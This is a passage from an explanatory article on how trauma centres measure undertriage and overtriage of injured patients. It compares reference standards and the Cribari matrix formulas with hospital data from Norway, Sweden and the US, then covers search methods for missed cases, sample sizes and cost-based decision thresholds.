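- a blood transfusion within 4 hours of arrival
- transfer from the emergency department to an operating room within 90 minutes
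- transfer from the emergency department to interventional radiology, where doctors can block a bleeding vessel from inside
- transfer from the emergency department to intensive care, with a stay there of at least 3 days
- mechanical ventilation in the first 3 days, not counting anesthesia
- death within 60 hours

The Standardized Triage Assessment Tool (STAT) combines NFTI with the ISS test from the matrix method, and counts a triage decision as an error only if it is an error under both tests. A patient without a full team is undertriaged only if the ISS is 16 or more and the patient met NFTI. A patient with a full team is overtriaged only if the ISS is below 16 and the patient met none of the NFTI criteria. The woman with the torn spleen counts as undertriaged under the matrix method but not under STAT.

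*Avoiding Cribari gridlock 2* (Roden-Foreman, Rapier and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on 97,282 encounters at 38 adult and pediatric trauma centers. Overtriage was 53.5 percent by the matrix and 30.8 percent by STAT, and undertriage was 17.2 and 3.6 percent. As a group, the centers miss both of the College's 2014 targets by the matrix and meet both by STAT, although the patients' care was the same. Individual centers can still fall short. At the center studied in *Cribari, does it apply in real time?* (Thede, Jensen and colleagues, 2024), adding NFTI lowered overtriage from 73 to 56 percent.

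STAT can only remove errors from the matrix's list, so its error rates would be lower or equal even if it were no more accurate. The better evidence for its accuracy is that its classifications were more strongly associated than the matrix's with complications and length of stay. Part of that result follows from the definition, though, because three days in intensive care is one of the NFTI criteria and also lengthens a patient's stay.

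STAT also fails to count one group of undertriaged patients. A man with an ISS of 9 might bleed heavily, get a transfusion and reach the operating room within an hour, all with a limited team. He would meet NFTI, but his score is too low for either STAT or the matrix to count him as undertriaged. The German registry data suggest that such patients are not rare.

Researchers can close this gap by counting patients who meet either test. *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* defined major trauma as an ISS above 15 "and/or" NFTI. *Evaluating age-based vital sign cutoffs for pediatric trauma*, a study of Japanese data, required both. The Spanish rule would count both the man with the ISS of 9 and the woman with the torn spleen, while the Japanese rule would count neither.

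### Whether a treatment standard is circular

NFTI may be biased because the choice of team can affect which interventions a patient gets. A full team has more people ready to transfuse, intubate and operate, so its patients may get more interventions than they would have from a limited team. Full activations would then appear justified more often than they were, and patients without the full team would more often appear not to have needed it. This would lower both measured overtriage and measured undertriage, making the hospital's triage look more accurate than it is.

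The Fresno data suggest that this is not the main explanation for the differences between the groups. Patients who got a full team had much worse coma scores and blood pressure at their first readings, before treatment could have had much effect. The rate of brain surgery hardly varied with team size, as one would expect if surgeons were responding to the injury. The objection is stronger for decisions that leave more room for judgment, such as whether to keep a patient in intensive care for two days or three, which can depend on local habits and on whether a bed is free elsewhere in the hospital.

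Requiring a high ISS as well does not solve the problem. If a limited team fails to give a badly injured patient a transfusion that a full team would have given, the patient may not meet NFTI. STAT then does not count the case as undertriage, despite the high ISS, unless the patient dies early. The ISS has a milder version of the same fault. Fuller and colleagues note that it depends on how much imaging a patient gets, and a full team that orders more scans will find more injuries. Vital signs on arrival are less affected by this bias, which is a reason to include them in the standard, as the German researchers propose.

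### What case review adds

Hospitals usually have a reviewer read the chart of a flagged case and decide whether it was really an error. The reviewer can consider things a formula leaves out, such as a patient's refusal of surgery.

Dunham and colleagues show how much the method of deciding can change the undertriage rate. Of 1,031 patients who had only a consultation, 218 (21.1 percent) had an ISS of 16 or more. The researchers sorted patients by ISS, coma score and bleeding inside the skull, and read the charts where those left doubt. They counted 113 patients (11.0 percent) as undertriaged. Among 60 patients with a high ISS but no bleeding inside the skull, they judged that 46 had been triaged correctly, mostly people with broken ribs and normal breathing. The other 14 included patients with paralyzed limbs and patients who needed an emergency splenectomy.

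Reviewers also know the outcome, so a vague complaint in the ambulance notes can look like a clear warning once the patient has died. Dunham and colleagues limited this hindsight by asking what staff could have known on arrival. Forty-three patients had come straight from the scene with bleeding inside the skull, a high ISS and a perfect coma score of 15. Twelve of them needed intensive care because the blood was pressing on the brain, but the researchers classed all 43 as correctly triaged because nothing on arrival pointed to the danger. Another 22 patients with the same problem had come from other hospitals, and the researchers classed them as undertriaged because the referring doctors would already have known about it.

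That rule is fair to the staff, but it can hide a weakness in the criteria. If 12 of 43 alert patients turn out to need intensive care for pressure on the brain, a hospital might want to change its triggers, but it won't see the pattern if it records all 12 triage decisions as correct. For each case, it needs to record both whether the patient needed the full team and whether staff could have known.

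Reviewers also can't find triage errors in charts they don't open. Dunham and colleagues assumed that triage was correct for 782 consultation patients with an ISS below 16, and 12 of those patients died or went to hospice care.

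## Calculating the two error rates

A hospital applies its chosen reference standard to its charts, counts the errors, and divides to get each rate. Researchers disagree about which denominator to use, and the choice can change an undertriage rate more than 300-fold.

### The matrix, cell by cell

Many US trauma centers use the matrix method, which the American College of Surgeons introduced in its 2014 manual. It is also called the Cribari matrix, after Chris Cribari, a surgeon who was one of the manual's editors. The rows give the level of response a patient got, the columns give the severity of the injuries, and the letters A to I label the cells. The numbers below come from the Fresno center that Davis and colleagues studied, and the bottom row shows consultations.

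| | Not major trauma | Major trauma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-level team | A = 848 | B = 1,026 | C = 1,874 |
| Midlevel team | D = 683 | E = 378 | F = 1,061 |
| No team | G = 3,218 | H = 878 | I = 4,096 |

The manual prints two formulas beside the table:

Matrix overtriage = A / C = 848 / 1,874 = 45 percent

Matrix undertriage = (E + H) / (F + I) = 1,256 / 5,157 = 24 percent

Matrix overtriage is the share of full-team calls that went to patients without major trauma. Matrix undertriage is the number of major trauma patients who did not get the full team, divided by all patients who did not get it. That denominator therefore includes 3,901 people with lesser injuries (D + G) for whom the hospital was right not to call the full team.

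The 5 percent limit comes from the manual's text on the choice of hospital, where undertriage most naturally means a share of all major trauma patients. Fresno's rate is 55 percent (1,256 of 2,282) when calculated that way. Researchers still compare matrix results with the limit.

### Four rates from one hospital

The denominators matter even more at Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen, Norway. *Undertriage of major trauma patients at a university hospital* (Nordgarden, Odland and colleagues, 2018) covers 30,444 patients admitted there in 2013 with an injury code in their records. Haukeland had a single trauma team, so the table needs only two rows. The paper sets the cutoff for major trauma at an ISS of 15, which gives the same result as 16 because an ISS is the sum of three squares, and no three squares add up to 15.

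| | Not major trauma | Major trauma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma team | 284 | 85 | 369 |
| No trauma team | 30,065 | 10 | 30,075 |
| Total | 30,349 | 95 | 30,444 |

These cells yield two rates for each kind of error.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fraction | 10 / 95 | 10.5% |
| Matrix undertriage | 10 / 30,075 | 0.03% |
| Matrix overtriage | 284 / 369 | 77% |
| False-positive rate | 284 / 30,349 | 0.9% |

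In one year, the hospital's staff missed ten seriously injured patients and called the team unnecessarily five or six times a week. Depending on how it calculates the rates, the hospital could truthfully report 0.03 percent undertriage and 0.9 percent overtriage, well within the College's 2014 limits, or 10.5 percent and 77 percent, which exceed both limits.

Two of the rates are tiny because their denominators include the 30,065 patients who had lesser injuries and no trauma team. The injury codes cover poisonings and complications of surgery as well as minor wounds, so few of these patients were candidates for a team. Nordgarden and colleagues excluded departments that rarely see trauma and injuries too slight to matter, then read 2,579 charts to look for missed cases. If those charts were the denominator, the same ten patients would produce a matrix undertriage rate of about 0.4 percent,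 more than ten times as high.

Norwegian researchers had already recognized the problem with overtriage. In *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, Rehn, Lossius and colleagues (2012) explain that their hospital in Stavanger treats about 3,400 people a year who have only minor injuries. Staff seldom consider these patients for a trauma team, and the group is hard to define. Including them would strongly bias a false-positive rate, so the researchers measured overtriage as a share of team calls. An earlier Norwegian study, *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, gives the same reason. The argument also applies to matrix undertriage, because its denominator includes the same patients. Both studies use the missed fraction for undertriage.

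Other studies use the false-positive rate for overtriage, as in *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage*, a simulation with US and Swedish registry data. "False-positive rate" also has more than one meaning, and *Beware of the Differing Definitions for the False-Positive Rate* (2021), a letter about antibody tests, advises authors to state which one they are using.

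### How the share of serious cases changes the rates

Let p be the prevalence of major trauma, m the missed fraction and f the false-positive rate. Missed serious cases are then a share pm of all patients, and patients with lesser injuries who did not get the full team are a share (1 − p)(1 − f). Together they make up everyone without the full team. The same reasoning works for those who had it, so:

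Matrix undertriage = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Matrix overtriage = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p(1 − m)]

Suppose only the mix of patients changes, while staff still miss 20 percent of serious cases and call the full team for 20 percent of the others, as in the invented table of 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence of major trauma | Missed fraction | Matrix undertriage | Matrix overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
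| 5% | 20% | 1.3% | 83% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 50% |
| 30% | 20% | 9.7% | 37% |

The matrix will make a community hospital that sees mostly minor injuries look safer but more wasteful than a referral center with equally skilled staff.

A hospital that never calls a full team has a missed fraction of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0. The first formula then gives a matrix undertriage of p, the prevalence of serious injury. If fewer than 5 percent of its patients are seriously injured, the hospital meets a 5 percent target despite missing all of them. Haukeland's matrix undertriage would have been 0.3 percent (95 of 30,444) without a trauma team. Matrix overtriage would not reveal the problem either, because with no calls it is zero divided by zero.

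The target is also loose in less extreme cases. Setting matrix undertriage to 5 percent and solving for m gives the largest missed fraction that a hospital can have and still pass:

m = (1 − p)(1 − f) / 19p

The 19 is 0.95 / 0.05. At 10 percent prevalence and a false-positive rate of 20 percent, a hospital can miss 38 percent of its serious cases and still meet the 5 percent matrix target. In Fresno, where about a third of the patients had major trauma, the limit is 9 percent of those patients, or 205, but 1,256 of them went without a full team. The same matrix target is therefore more lenient at hospitals where serious injury is rarer.

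The formula for the missed fraction does not include prevalence, but the fraction still depends on the kinds of serious cases a hospital sees. A hospital whose serious cases are mostly older people who fell at home will probably miss a larger share of them than one whose serious cases are mostly from car crashes, even if both use the same criteria.

### When the denominator shrinks

Sweden provided a real test of the matrix when it changed its national criteria for trauma teams. The new criteria, which hospitals began to adopt in late 2016, dropped many of the triggers that called a limited team based on how an accident happened. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019), known as the TRAUMALERT study, compared equal periods before and after the change at five hospitals and included 1,882 patients. Its results follow,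 with false-positive rates calculated from its counts.

| | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,187 | 695 |
| Patients with major trauma | 93 | 79 |
| Major trauma without a full team | 50 | 39 |
| Matrix undertriage | 50 / 1,037 = 4.8% | 39 / 551 = 7.1% |
| Missed fraction | 50 / 93 = 53.8% | 39 / 79 = 49.4% |
| Matrix overtriage | 107 / 150 = 71.3% | 104 / 144 = 72.2% |
| False-positive rate | 107 / 1,094 = 9.8% | 104 / 616 = 16.9% |

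Undertriage rose above the 5 percent threshold when calculated with the matrix but fell slightly when calculated as the missed fraction. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.063 and p = 0.565, respectively), so the study does not establish that undertriage rose or fell.

The two measures disagree because the new criteria removed many patients with almost no injury from the denominator of matrix undertriage, where they had kept the rate low. Limited-team calls fell from 988 to 531, and 88 percent of the reduction was among patients with an ISS of 0 to 2. If the denominator had still included as many patients with lesser injuries as before, the 39 missed cases would have produced a rate of 3.8 percent, an apparent improvement.

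Linder and colleagues expected this and also reported the missed fraction, because the new criteria were meant to reduce limited-team calls. They describe the matrix's dependence on the number of these calls as an inherent error. A hospital that wanted a good matrix score would have a reason to keep sending limited teams to patients with minor injuries.

The false-positive rate rose by more than two thirds, although unnecessary full-team calls fell slightly, from 107 to 104. The formulas above treat that rate as fixed when prevalence changes, but in Sweden it changed because the patients who dropped out of the count were the easiest to sort. The missed fraction and matrix overtriage both stayed fairly steady, and neither includes patients with lesser injuries who did not get a full team.

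The size of the missed fraction is more worrying than the change in it. About half of the patients with major trauma had no full team under either set of criteria, at hospitals whose matrix undertriage had been within the 5 percent limit. Linder and colleagues conclude that the new criteria are safe because the error rates did not change significantly. That is a reasonable comparison with the old criteria, but it doesn't show that either set was good enough. They acknowledge that the criteria may need further revision and note that nobody has defined an acceptable level for the missed fraction. Nordgarden and colleagues, by contrast, apply the 5 percent limit to it.

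A registry's inclusion rules also affect the matrix. The Swedish registry includes every patient for whom a hospital called a full or limited team, plus anyone else with a New Injury Severity Score above 15. It leaves out patients with minor injuries and no team. If a hospital with only one kind of team used those rules, nearly everyone in its "no team" row would have major trauma, and matrix undertriage would be close to 100 percent even if the hospital had missed only one case.

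### Whether a limited team counts as a miss

Under the matrix, a seriously injured patient who gets a midlevel trauma team is undertriaged. Some researchers count that patient as correctly triaged, and this choice can reverse a study's findings.

In 2009 the hospital in Stavanger replaced its single team of 13 people with two tiers, a full team of 13 and a reduced team of four. Rehn and colleagues counted either team as a response, but their data can also be used to calculate the error rates when only the full team counts.

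| | Before, one team | After, either team counts | After, only the full team counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fraction | 166 / 585 = 28.4% | 35 / 183 = 19.1% | 75 / 183 = 41.0% |
| Matrix overtriage | 670 / 1,089 = 61.5% | 374 / 522 = 71.6% | 124 / 232 = 53.4% |

The hospital has fewer missed serious cases and more unnecessary calls if calls to either team count than if only calls to the full team count.

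The first version seems fair in Stavanger, since the same surgeon led both teams and the smaller one could quickly become a full one. It would be harder to defend at a hospital where the limited team has half an hour to arrive. The choice also matters in the Ohio data from Dunham and colleagues, where 363 of 565 patients with a high ISS (64.2 percent) had no full team, but only 218 (38.6 percent) had no team of either kind.

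### The dispute over the undertriage formula

In *Trauma Undertriage and Overtriage Rates*, a letter to a medical journal, Peng and Xiang (2016) argue that the matrix formula for undertriage is wrong. They identify it as the false omission rate (1 minus the negative predictive value), which is the share of patients without the full team who had major trauma. In their view, patients with minor injuries cannot be undertriaged and so do not belong in the denominator. They would use the missed fraction instead. They find the matrix formula for overtriage reasonable.

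Some researchers have adopted their version. The Swiss study *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* used it and reported undertriage of 19.7 percent (80 of 406 patients).

Dunham and colleagues disagree. The two formulas give 64.2 and 21.7 percent for their hospital, and Dunham and colleagues consider the higher figure highly debatable. They argue that patients with a high ISS who had only a consultation were much less sick than those for whom the hospital called a team, so the two groups should not be counted in the same denominator.

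That is an objection to using the ISS as a reference standard. If many of the 363 patients did not need a full team, they should be removed from the numerator, and both rates would fall. The objection does not justify adding patients with minor injuries to the denominator. A hospital also has to count the serious cases it caught to calculate what share of all its serious cases they make up.

The matrix is easier to defend as a way to find cases for review. The College's manual calls it a "simple method" for identifying those cases and says hospitals can calculate the rates after staff have reviewed and validated them. The Washington State Department of Health describes it as a standard registry report that highlights patients who were "potentially" over- or undertriaged. A registrar can produce it from data the hospital already holds. Davis and colleagues say many centers use it for this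 reason instead of more labor-intensive methods, although the researchers found no published study that had validated it.

Staff can also use the false omission rate to estimate how likely a patient is to have major trauma when they decide against a full team. In Fresno the rate was about one in four, which is useful to know even if many of those patients did well.

But this defense mostly supports the list of patients, which is the same whichever denominator a hospital uses. It doesn't justify comparing the percentage with a 5 percent limit, because readers will take "5 percent undertriage" to mean that the hospital missed one in 20 serious cases. Studies also tend to skip the review that the manual recommends. Davis and colleagues and the Swedish researchers, for example, calculated their rates from registry scores alone. Peng and Xiang are right about the rate, and hospitals can keep using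 the matrix to choose charts for review.

The missed fraction is an imprecise estimate because its denominator is small. Its accuracy also depends on how well the hospital searches for serious cases.

### A template for reporting

Authors can prevent most of this confusion by publishing the raw counts. Holmberg, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, studied 626 patients at six Swedish hospitals and gave both versions of undertriage, 47 of 421 (11.2 percent) and 47 of 163 (28.8 percent). Because they included the counts, readers can also see that their overtriage figure, 102 of 205 full-team calls (49.8 percent), doesn't fit the rest of the paper. They report elsewhere that 116 of the 205 patients were severely injured, which leaves 89 overtriaged (43.4 percent). The 102 may be a slip, since it is also the number of severely injured patients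 who met one of the 16 criteria for the full team.

Authors also need to say how they chose the patients. *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks* prints all four cells for each triage tool it tested, with confidence limits. About 35 percent of its 2,757 patients were serious cases, far more than crews normally see, because its case-cohort design deliberately includes extra serious cases. Sensitivity and specificity, which the table reports, can remain valid under that kind of sampling, but matrix rates calculated from the same cells would not apply to any real ambulance service.

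Each rate should have a confidence interval, and the method matters when there are few errors. Lossius and colleagues used the textbook formula, in which P is the observed rate and n its denominator:

P ± 1.96 × √(P(1 − P) / n)

For Haukeland's 10 missed cases among 95, this gives 4.4 to 16.7 percent, which is compatible with a true rate of 5 percent. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small counts, gives 5.8 to 18.3 percent, which is not. For k errors among n patients it is:

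[k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k) / n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84)

The template below uses the Swedish results under the new criteria, with 95 percent Wilson intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patients counted | Everyone for whom a hospital called a team, plus others with a New Injury Severity Score above 15; no transfers |
| Reference standard | ISS above 15 |
| Response that counts | Full team only |
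| Full team, not major trauma | 104 |
| Full team, major trauma | 40 |
| No full team, not major trauma | 512 |
| No full team, major trauma | 39 |
| Missed fraction (of 79 patients with major trauma) | 49.4% (38.6 to 60.2) |
| Matrix undertriage (of 551 patients without a full team) | 7.1% (5.2 to 9.5) |
| Matrix overtriage (of 144 patients with a full team) | 72.2% (64.4 to 78.9) |
| False-positive rate (of 616 patients without major trauma) | 16.9% (14.1 to 20.0) |

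A hospital with a limited team should split each "no full team" count into patients who got the limited team and patients who got no team. Readers who consider a limited team adequate can then recalculate the rates.

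## Finding the cases that were missed

A trauma center can list every patient who got its full trauma team, because staff record each call. To measure overtriage, a registrar looks up the injury scores of the patients on that list. There is no such list of patients who needed the team and didn't get it. Some are on ordinary wards, some are in other hospitals and some have died, and their records are mixed in with those of thousands of people who had minor injuries.

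*Evaluation of a university hospital trauma team activation protocol*, an earlier study of the hospital in Tromsø, shows the difference in a two-by-two table. The trauma team met 382 patients, 272 of whom had an ISS of 15 or less, so overtriage was 71 percent. The researchers also found 51 patients with higher scores whom no team had met. The table lists the number of patients with lesser injuries and no team as "unknown". The missed fraction (51 of the 161 patients with scores above 15, or 32 percent) can be calculated without that number, but its accuracy depends on the researchers having found all the missed patients.

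Incomplete searching always makes the missed fraction look better. Suppose a hospital records every serious case that got the team but finds only a share s of the serious cases that did not. If the true missed fraction is m, the hospital will measure:

Measured missed fraction = sm / [sm + (1 − m)]

A hospital that misses 30 percent of its serious cases and finds half of those misses will report a miss rate of 18 percent (15 of the 85 serious cases it knows about), and one that never looks for missed cases will report zero.

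### Where missed patients disappear

Many missed patients stay at a community hospital that keeps no trauma registry, and registry entry rules exclude others. The National Trauma Data Bank, which standardizes US registry records, includes only patients who have an injury diagnosis from a set list and who died in a trauma center, were admitted to one, or were transferred in or out. Norway's broader rules include patients whom no trauma team met if they had a New Injury Severity Score above 12, a serious head injury, or a penetrating wound to the head, neck, torso or upper part of a limb. But staff have to find these patients before they can enter them. In *Undertriage in trauma* (2020), Jeppesen, Cuevas-Østrem and colleagues surveyed the registrars at Norwegian trauma hospitals, and only 19 of the 37 hospitals that replied identified and reported undertriage. The main obstacle was a lack of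 time and resources, and 19 hospitals said their managers had not asked for the figure.

Norwegian hospitals have since improved. Ringdal, Holm and Røise (2025), in *The Norwegian national trauma registry*, report that 28 of 38 hospitals search systematically for missed cases, seven search less thoroughly and three do not search. A check at eight hospitals found that the registry had captured 92.2 percent of eligible patients, including all those who got a trauma team.

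Even with that second figure, the registry may have missed almost half of the eligible patients who had no team. Of every 1,000 eligible patients, it would contain 922. Nationally, about 89 percent of registered patients had a team, so 825 of the 922 would have had one and 97 would not. All 78 unregistered patients would also have had no team. If the eight hospitals had the national mix of patients, the registry captured only 97 of 175 eligible patients without a team, or 55 percent. Ringdal and colleagues reasonably say that the gap hardly affects the overall picture of injury severity, but it could change the undertriage rate considerably. Their rate for 2023, 24.0 percent (254 of 1,060 patients), uses only the hospitals that search systematically. If those hospitals found 80 percent of their eligible patients without a team, the true rate would be about 28 percent.

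Some patients die before anyone can enter them in a hospital database. Norway's registry is meant to include patients who die at the scene or in transit after crews have started treatment, but its data are incomplete, partly because privacy rules prevent forensic institutes from sharing theirs. Hospital admission databases also leave out people who die in the emergency department.

Others are diagnosed late. Jeppesen and colleagues describe older people who fall at home and have few complaints despite bleeding inside the head or elsewhere. They often go to a community clinic first. The Norwegian undertriage figure excludes patients who reach the hospital more than 48 hours after the injury. This is fair to the emergency department, but it also excludes patients who reach the hospital three days later because a clinic missed their injury.

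### A count of the missing patients

Newgard, Fu and colleagues measured how much these gaps matter in *Deaths and high-risk trauma patients missed by standard trauma data sources* (2017). They started from ambulance records in seven counties of Oregon and Washington, so they included patients regardless of which hospital the crew chose. In 2011, 44 ambulance agencies there took 53,487 injured people to hospitals. The researchers sampled 17,633 of them from 28 hospitals, including 11 that were not trauma centers, and weighted the sample to represent the whole group.

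They then checked which serious cases an analyst would still see with only a standard source of data. One group included the patients at Level I and II centers who met the National Trauma Data Bank's inclusion criteria. Another included every patient admitted to any of the hospitals, as a state's discharge database would.

| | All ambulance patients | Missing under registry rules | Missing from admissions |
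|---|---|---|---|
| ISS of 16 or more | 1,745 | 39.2% | 10.5% |
| Critical treatment or death within 24 hours | 923 | 23.8% | 13.1% |
| Death in the emergency department or hospital | 520 | 62.1% | 23.3% |

A further 158 people died at the scene and are in none of these groups.

The registry data understated the rate at which crews missed serious cases and overstated the rate at which they sent people to trauma centers unnecessarily. Among patients who met the registry rules, crews failed to identify 6.6 percent of those with an ISS of 16 or more. The confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 11.4 percent, so an analyst with only these data could believe that the region met a 5 percent target. In the full population, crews missed 33.8 percent. The false-positive rate was 63.6 percent under the registry rules and 12.2 percent in the full population.

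This happens because patients are more likely to enter the registry if the crew recognizes that they are seriously injured. Of the 684 high-scoring patients whom the registry rules left out, only 17.4 percent met a field triage criterion according to the crew, 92 percent went first to a hospital below Level II, and two thirds were injured in falls. An analyst who uses registry data is therefore mostly testing crews on the patients they recognized.

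The 39 percent of high-scoring patients is a better guide to the size of the gap than the figure for deaths. The 323 people whose deaths would be missing had an average age of 78, and more than half had an ISS of 8 or less. Only about half had an injury as their main diagnosis, and 14 percent had sepsis or another bacterial infection. Many were probably ill people who had also fallen, and a trauma team might not have helped them. The gap could be smaller in practice, because Newgard and colleagues applied the national rules themselves and some hospitals and states record more patients than those rules require.

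### One center's rate and a population's rate

A trauma center can see some of its region's undertriage because other hospitals transfer patients to it. *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* reports a rate of 23.4 percent for the center in Granada, or 22 of 94 children over ten years. An ambulance or family had first taken each of the 22 to a closer hospital or clinic, although the trauma center was an estimated 30 minutes away or less. The rate covers only children who eventually reached the center's intensive care unit, and the researchers warn against treating it as the province's rate.

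National data avoid that problem. *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014) used a national sample of 2010 emergency visits to hospitals of every kind. The researchers counted patients with an ISS of 16 or more as undertriaged if they received their final care at a Level III center or a non-trauma hospital. After weighting, 57,609 of 169,523 patients, or 34.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 29.6 to 38.4), were undertriaged.

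The national figure of 34 percent is close to the 33.8 percent from Oregon and Washington, but partly by luck, since the national study measured where patients ended up and the other measured whether crews recognized them. The national sample also includes people who came by car or on foot, so the 34 percent isn't an error rate for ambulance crews.

It also leaves out transferred patients to avoid counting them at both hospitals. The researchers report that 30.3 percent of the major trauma patients who first went to a lower-level hospital later moved to another one, which implies about 25,000 transfers. If all of those patients reached a Level I or II center and appear in its records, nearly half of the country's major trauma patients had first gone to a lower-level hospital. A system judging its crews' first choice of hospital needs that higher figure, because the 34 percent reflects both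 the crews' choices and the hospitals' later transfers.

### Ways to search

The most complete method is to link ambulance records to hospital and death records, so that each patient has one history from the scene onward. *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks* linked ambulance records to the national trauma registry, using the number of the ambulance report. Where that number was missing or wrong, research paramedics compared details such as the vehicle's call sign, and a second researcher had to confirm each match. More than 95 percent of cases were matched. Of 959 patients who would have benefited from fast care at a major trauma center, crews had taken 513 elsewhere or had not called ahead for them. The count leaves out any serious cases that hospitals did not report to the registry.

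Records can't be linked without a shared identifier. In *Epidemiology of patients assessed for trauma by Swedish ambulance services*, ambulance records from nine regions often lacked the personal identity number needed for matching, and the trauma registry covered only 72.6 percent of the hospitals that receive trauma patients. An analyst can easily mistake an unmatched patient for one who wasn't badly hurt.

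Where full linkage costs too much, Newgard and colleagues suggest using regional discharge data as the least biased existing source. In their study, the missed fraction calculated from hospital admissions was 36.4 percent, close to the true 33.8 percent. Death certificates could help identify some of the people who died before admission or after going home.

Hospitals can also review late transfers and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Both are easy to find, because the receiving center knows which patients came from other hospitals and bed records show who moved from a ward to intensive care. But these reviews include only patients whose condition somebody eventually recognized. *Geographic Disparities in Re-triage Destinations Among Seriously Injured Californians* counted 43,066 cases from 2009 to 2018 in which a seriously injured patient went from the scene to a Level III or IV center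 or a hospital that was not a trauma center. In 79.4 percent of them, the hospital did not transfer the patient on the first day, so a review of first-day transfers would have found about one in five. Hospitals can learn from the individual cases these reviews find, but the reviews are a poor basis for calculating an undertriage rate.

The remaining method is to sample patients who got no activation and read their charts. In the invented population of 1,000, crews took 740 people to other hospitals, and 20 of them were seriously injured. A reviewer who reads 100 of those charts at random should find two or three serious cases. Finding three would suggest about 22 among the 740. But the reviewer has a 5 percent chance of finding none, even though crews missed 20 percent of the region's serious cases.

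Reviewers can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, for example among older people who fell, patients who had a head scan and patients who died. They then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If they open one in two charts in the high-risk group and one in 20 in the rest, a miss in the first group counts as two and a miss in the second as 20. They still need some low-risk charts, because otherwise they will find only the kinds of misses they expected. Newgard and colleagues sampled this way, by region, age, triage status and type of hospital.

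### How many serious cases are enough

Finding no misses proves little if there were few serious cases. If a hospital's true missed fraction is 5 percent, each serious case has a 95 percent chance of getting the right response. The chance that all of n independent cases do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true fraction is below 5 percent, the hospital needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5 percent or less:

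0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4

So the hospital needs 59 serious cases, all triaged correctly. At 10 percent prevalence, it would need the charts of about 590 patients to find that many. If the search turns up one or two misses, the hospital needs more cases. The last column below gives the chance that a good hospital, with a true missed fraction of 2 percent, would pass.

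| Misses allowed | Serious cases needed | Highest passing rate | Chance of passing at a true 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% | 55% |

To support the claim that the true rate is below 5 percent, the observed rate has to be far below 5 percent. With only 59 cases, a good hospital will usually fail this test, so failing is weak evidence that its triage is bad. Hospitals also need to choose the number of cases in advance. If a hospital with a true rate of exactly 5 percent checked its result at 59 cases, and continued to 93 and then 124 whenever it failed, it would pass about 9 percent of the time instead of 5.

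The calculation assumes that the search finds every miss. If it finds only half of them, the hospital needs 116 recorded cases without a miss instead of 59. Many hospitals would take years to collect that many. The center in Granada needed ten years to reach 94 children, and its confidence interval still runs from 15.3 to 33.3 percent.

### Averages that hide a group

Suppose crews miss 10 of 900 seriously injured younger adults and 38 of 100 older ones. The overall missed fraction is 4.8 percent, which meets a 5 percent target, even though 38 percent of the older patients go to the wrong hospital. In the US emergency data, the rate is likewise higher among people aged 85 and over (54.3 percent) than nationally (34.0 percent).

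A system can detect this only if it reports the rate for each group separately, which requires enough cases in each group. People aged 85 and over made up about 13 percent of the major trauma patients in those data, so a region would have to collect roughly 440 serious cases to get 59 in that group. The search is also likely to be least complete for older people, because registries most often lose track of patients who fall at home or are treated in smaller hospitals.

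## Working out a target from the costs of each error

A hospital that has calculated its missed fraction still has to decide what fraction to accept. The College's 2014 manual gives 5 percent without deriving it. Decision theory offers a way to derive a target, starting from the harm each kind of error does.

### The threshold for one patient

Let q be the crew's estimate of the probability that a patient is seriously injured. C_miss is the harm of taking a seriously injured patient to an ordinary hospital instead of a trauma center. C_false is the cost of taking a patient with lesser injuries to a trauma center instead of an ordinary hospital. Each compares two choices for the same patient, so someone who would die at either hospital adds nothing to C_miss.

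The expected cost of choosing the ordinary hospital is q × C_miss, and the expected cost of choosing the trauma center is (1 − q) × C_false. The trauma center is the better choice when:

q × C_miss > (1 − q) × C_false

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. If it does four times as much, the threshold is 20 percent. Suppose the crew treating the woman from the car crash put her chance of serious injury at 10 percent. They should take her to a trauma center under the first ratio and to an ordinary hospital under the second.

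Pauker and Kassirer set out this kind of reasoning for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds, because a doctor can often order a test before deciding. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. An ambulance crew has no scanner, so it needs only one threshold. A hospital's limited team works somewhat like a test, because it can examine the patient and then call for the full team. Limited teams therefore make most sense for patients whose risk is neither very low nor very high.

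### The best set of criteria

Trauma systems write criteria for whole populations. Looser criteria raise both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and plotting one against the other gives a curve on which each set of criteria is a point. With p for prevalence, m for the missed fraction and f for the false-positive rate, as before, the average cost of errors per patient is:

p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_false

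Loosening the criteria is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the cost it adds. The two balance at the point on the curve where:

(rise in sensitivity) / (rise in false-positive rate) = [(1 − p) / p] × [C_false / C_miss]

The left side is the slope of the curve, which is steep when the criteria are strict and flattens as they loosen. When serious injury is rare, the right side is large, so the best point is on the steep part and the criteria should be strict.

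This is equivalent to the one-patient rule. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of the patients whom slightly looser criteria would add. Multiplying it by the odds of serious injury in the population, p / (1 − p), gives the odds of serious injury among those added patients. At the best point, these odds equal C_false / C_miss.

The table shows four invented sets of criteria applied to 1,000 patients, 100 of them seriously injured.

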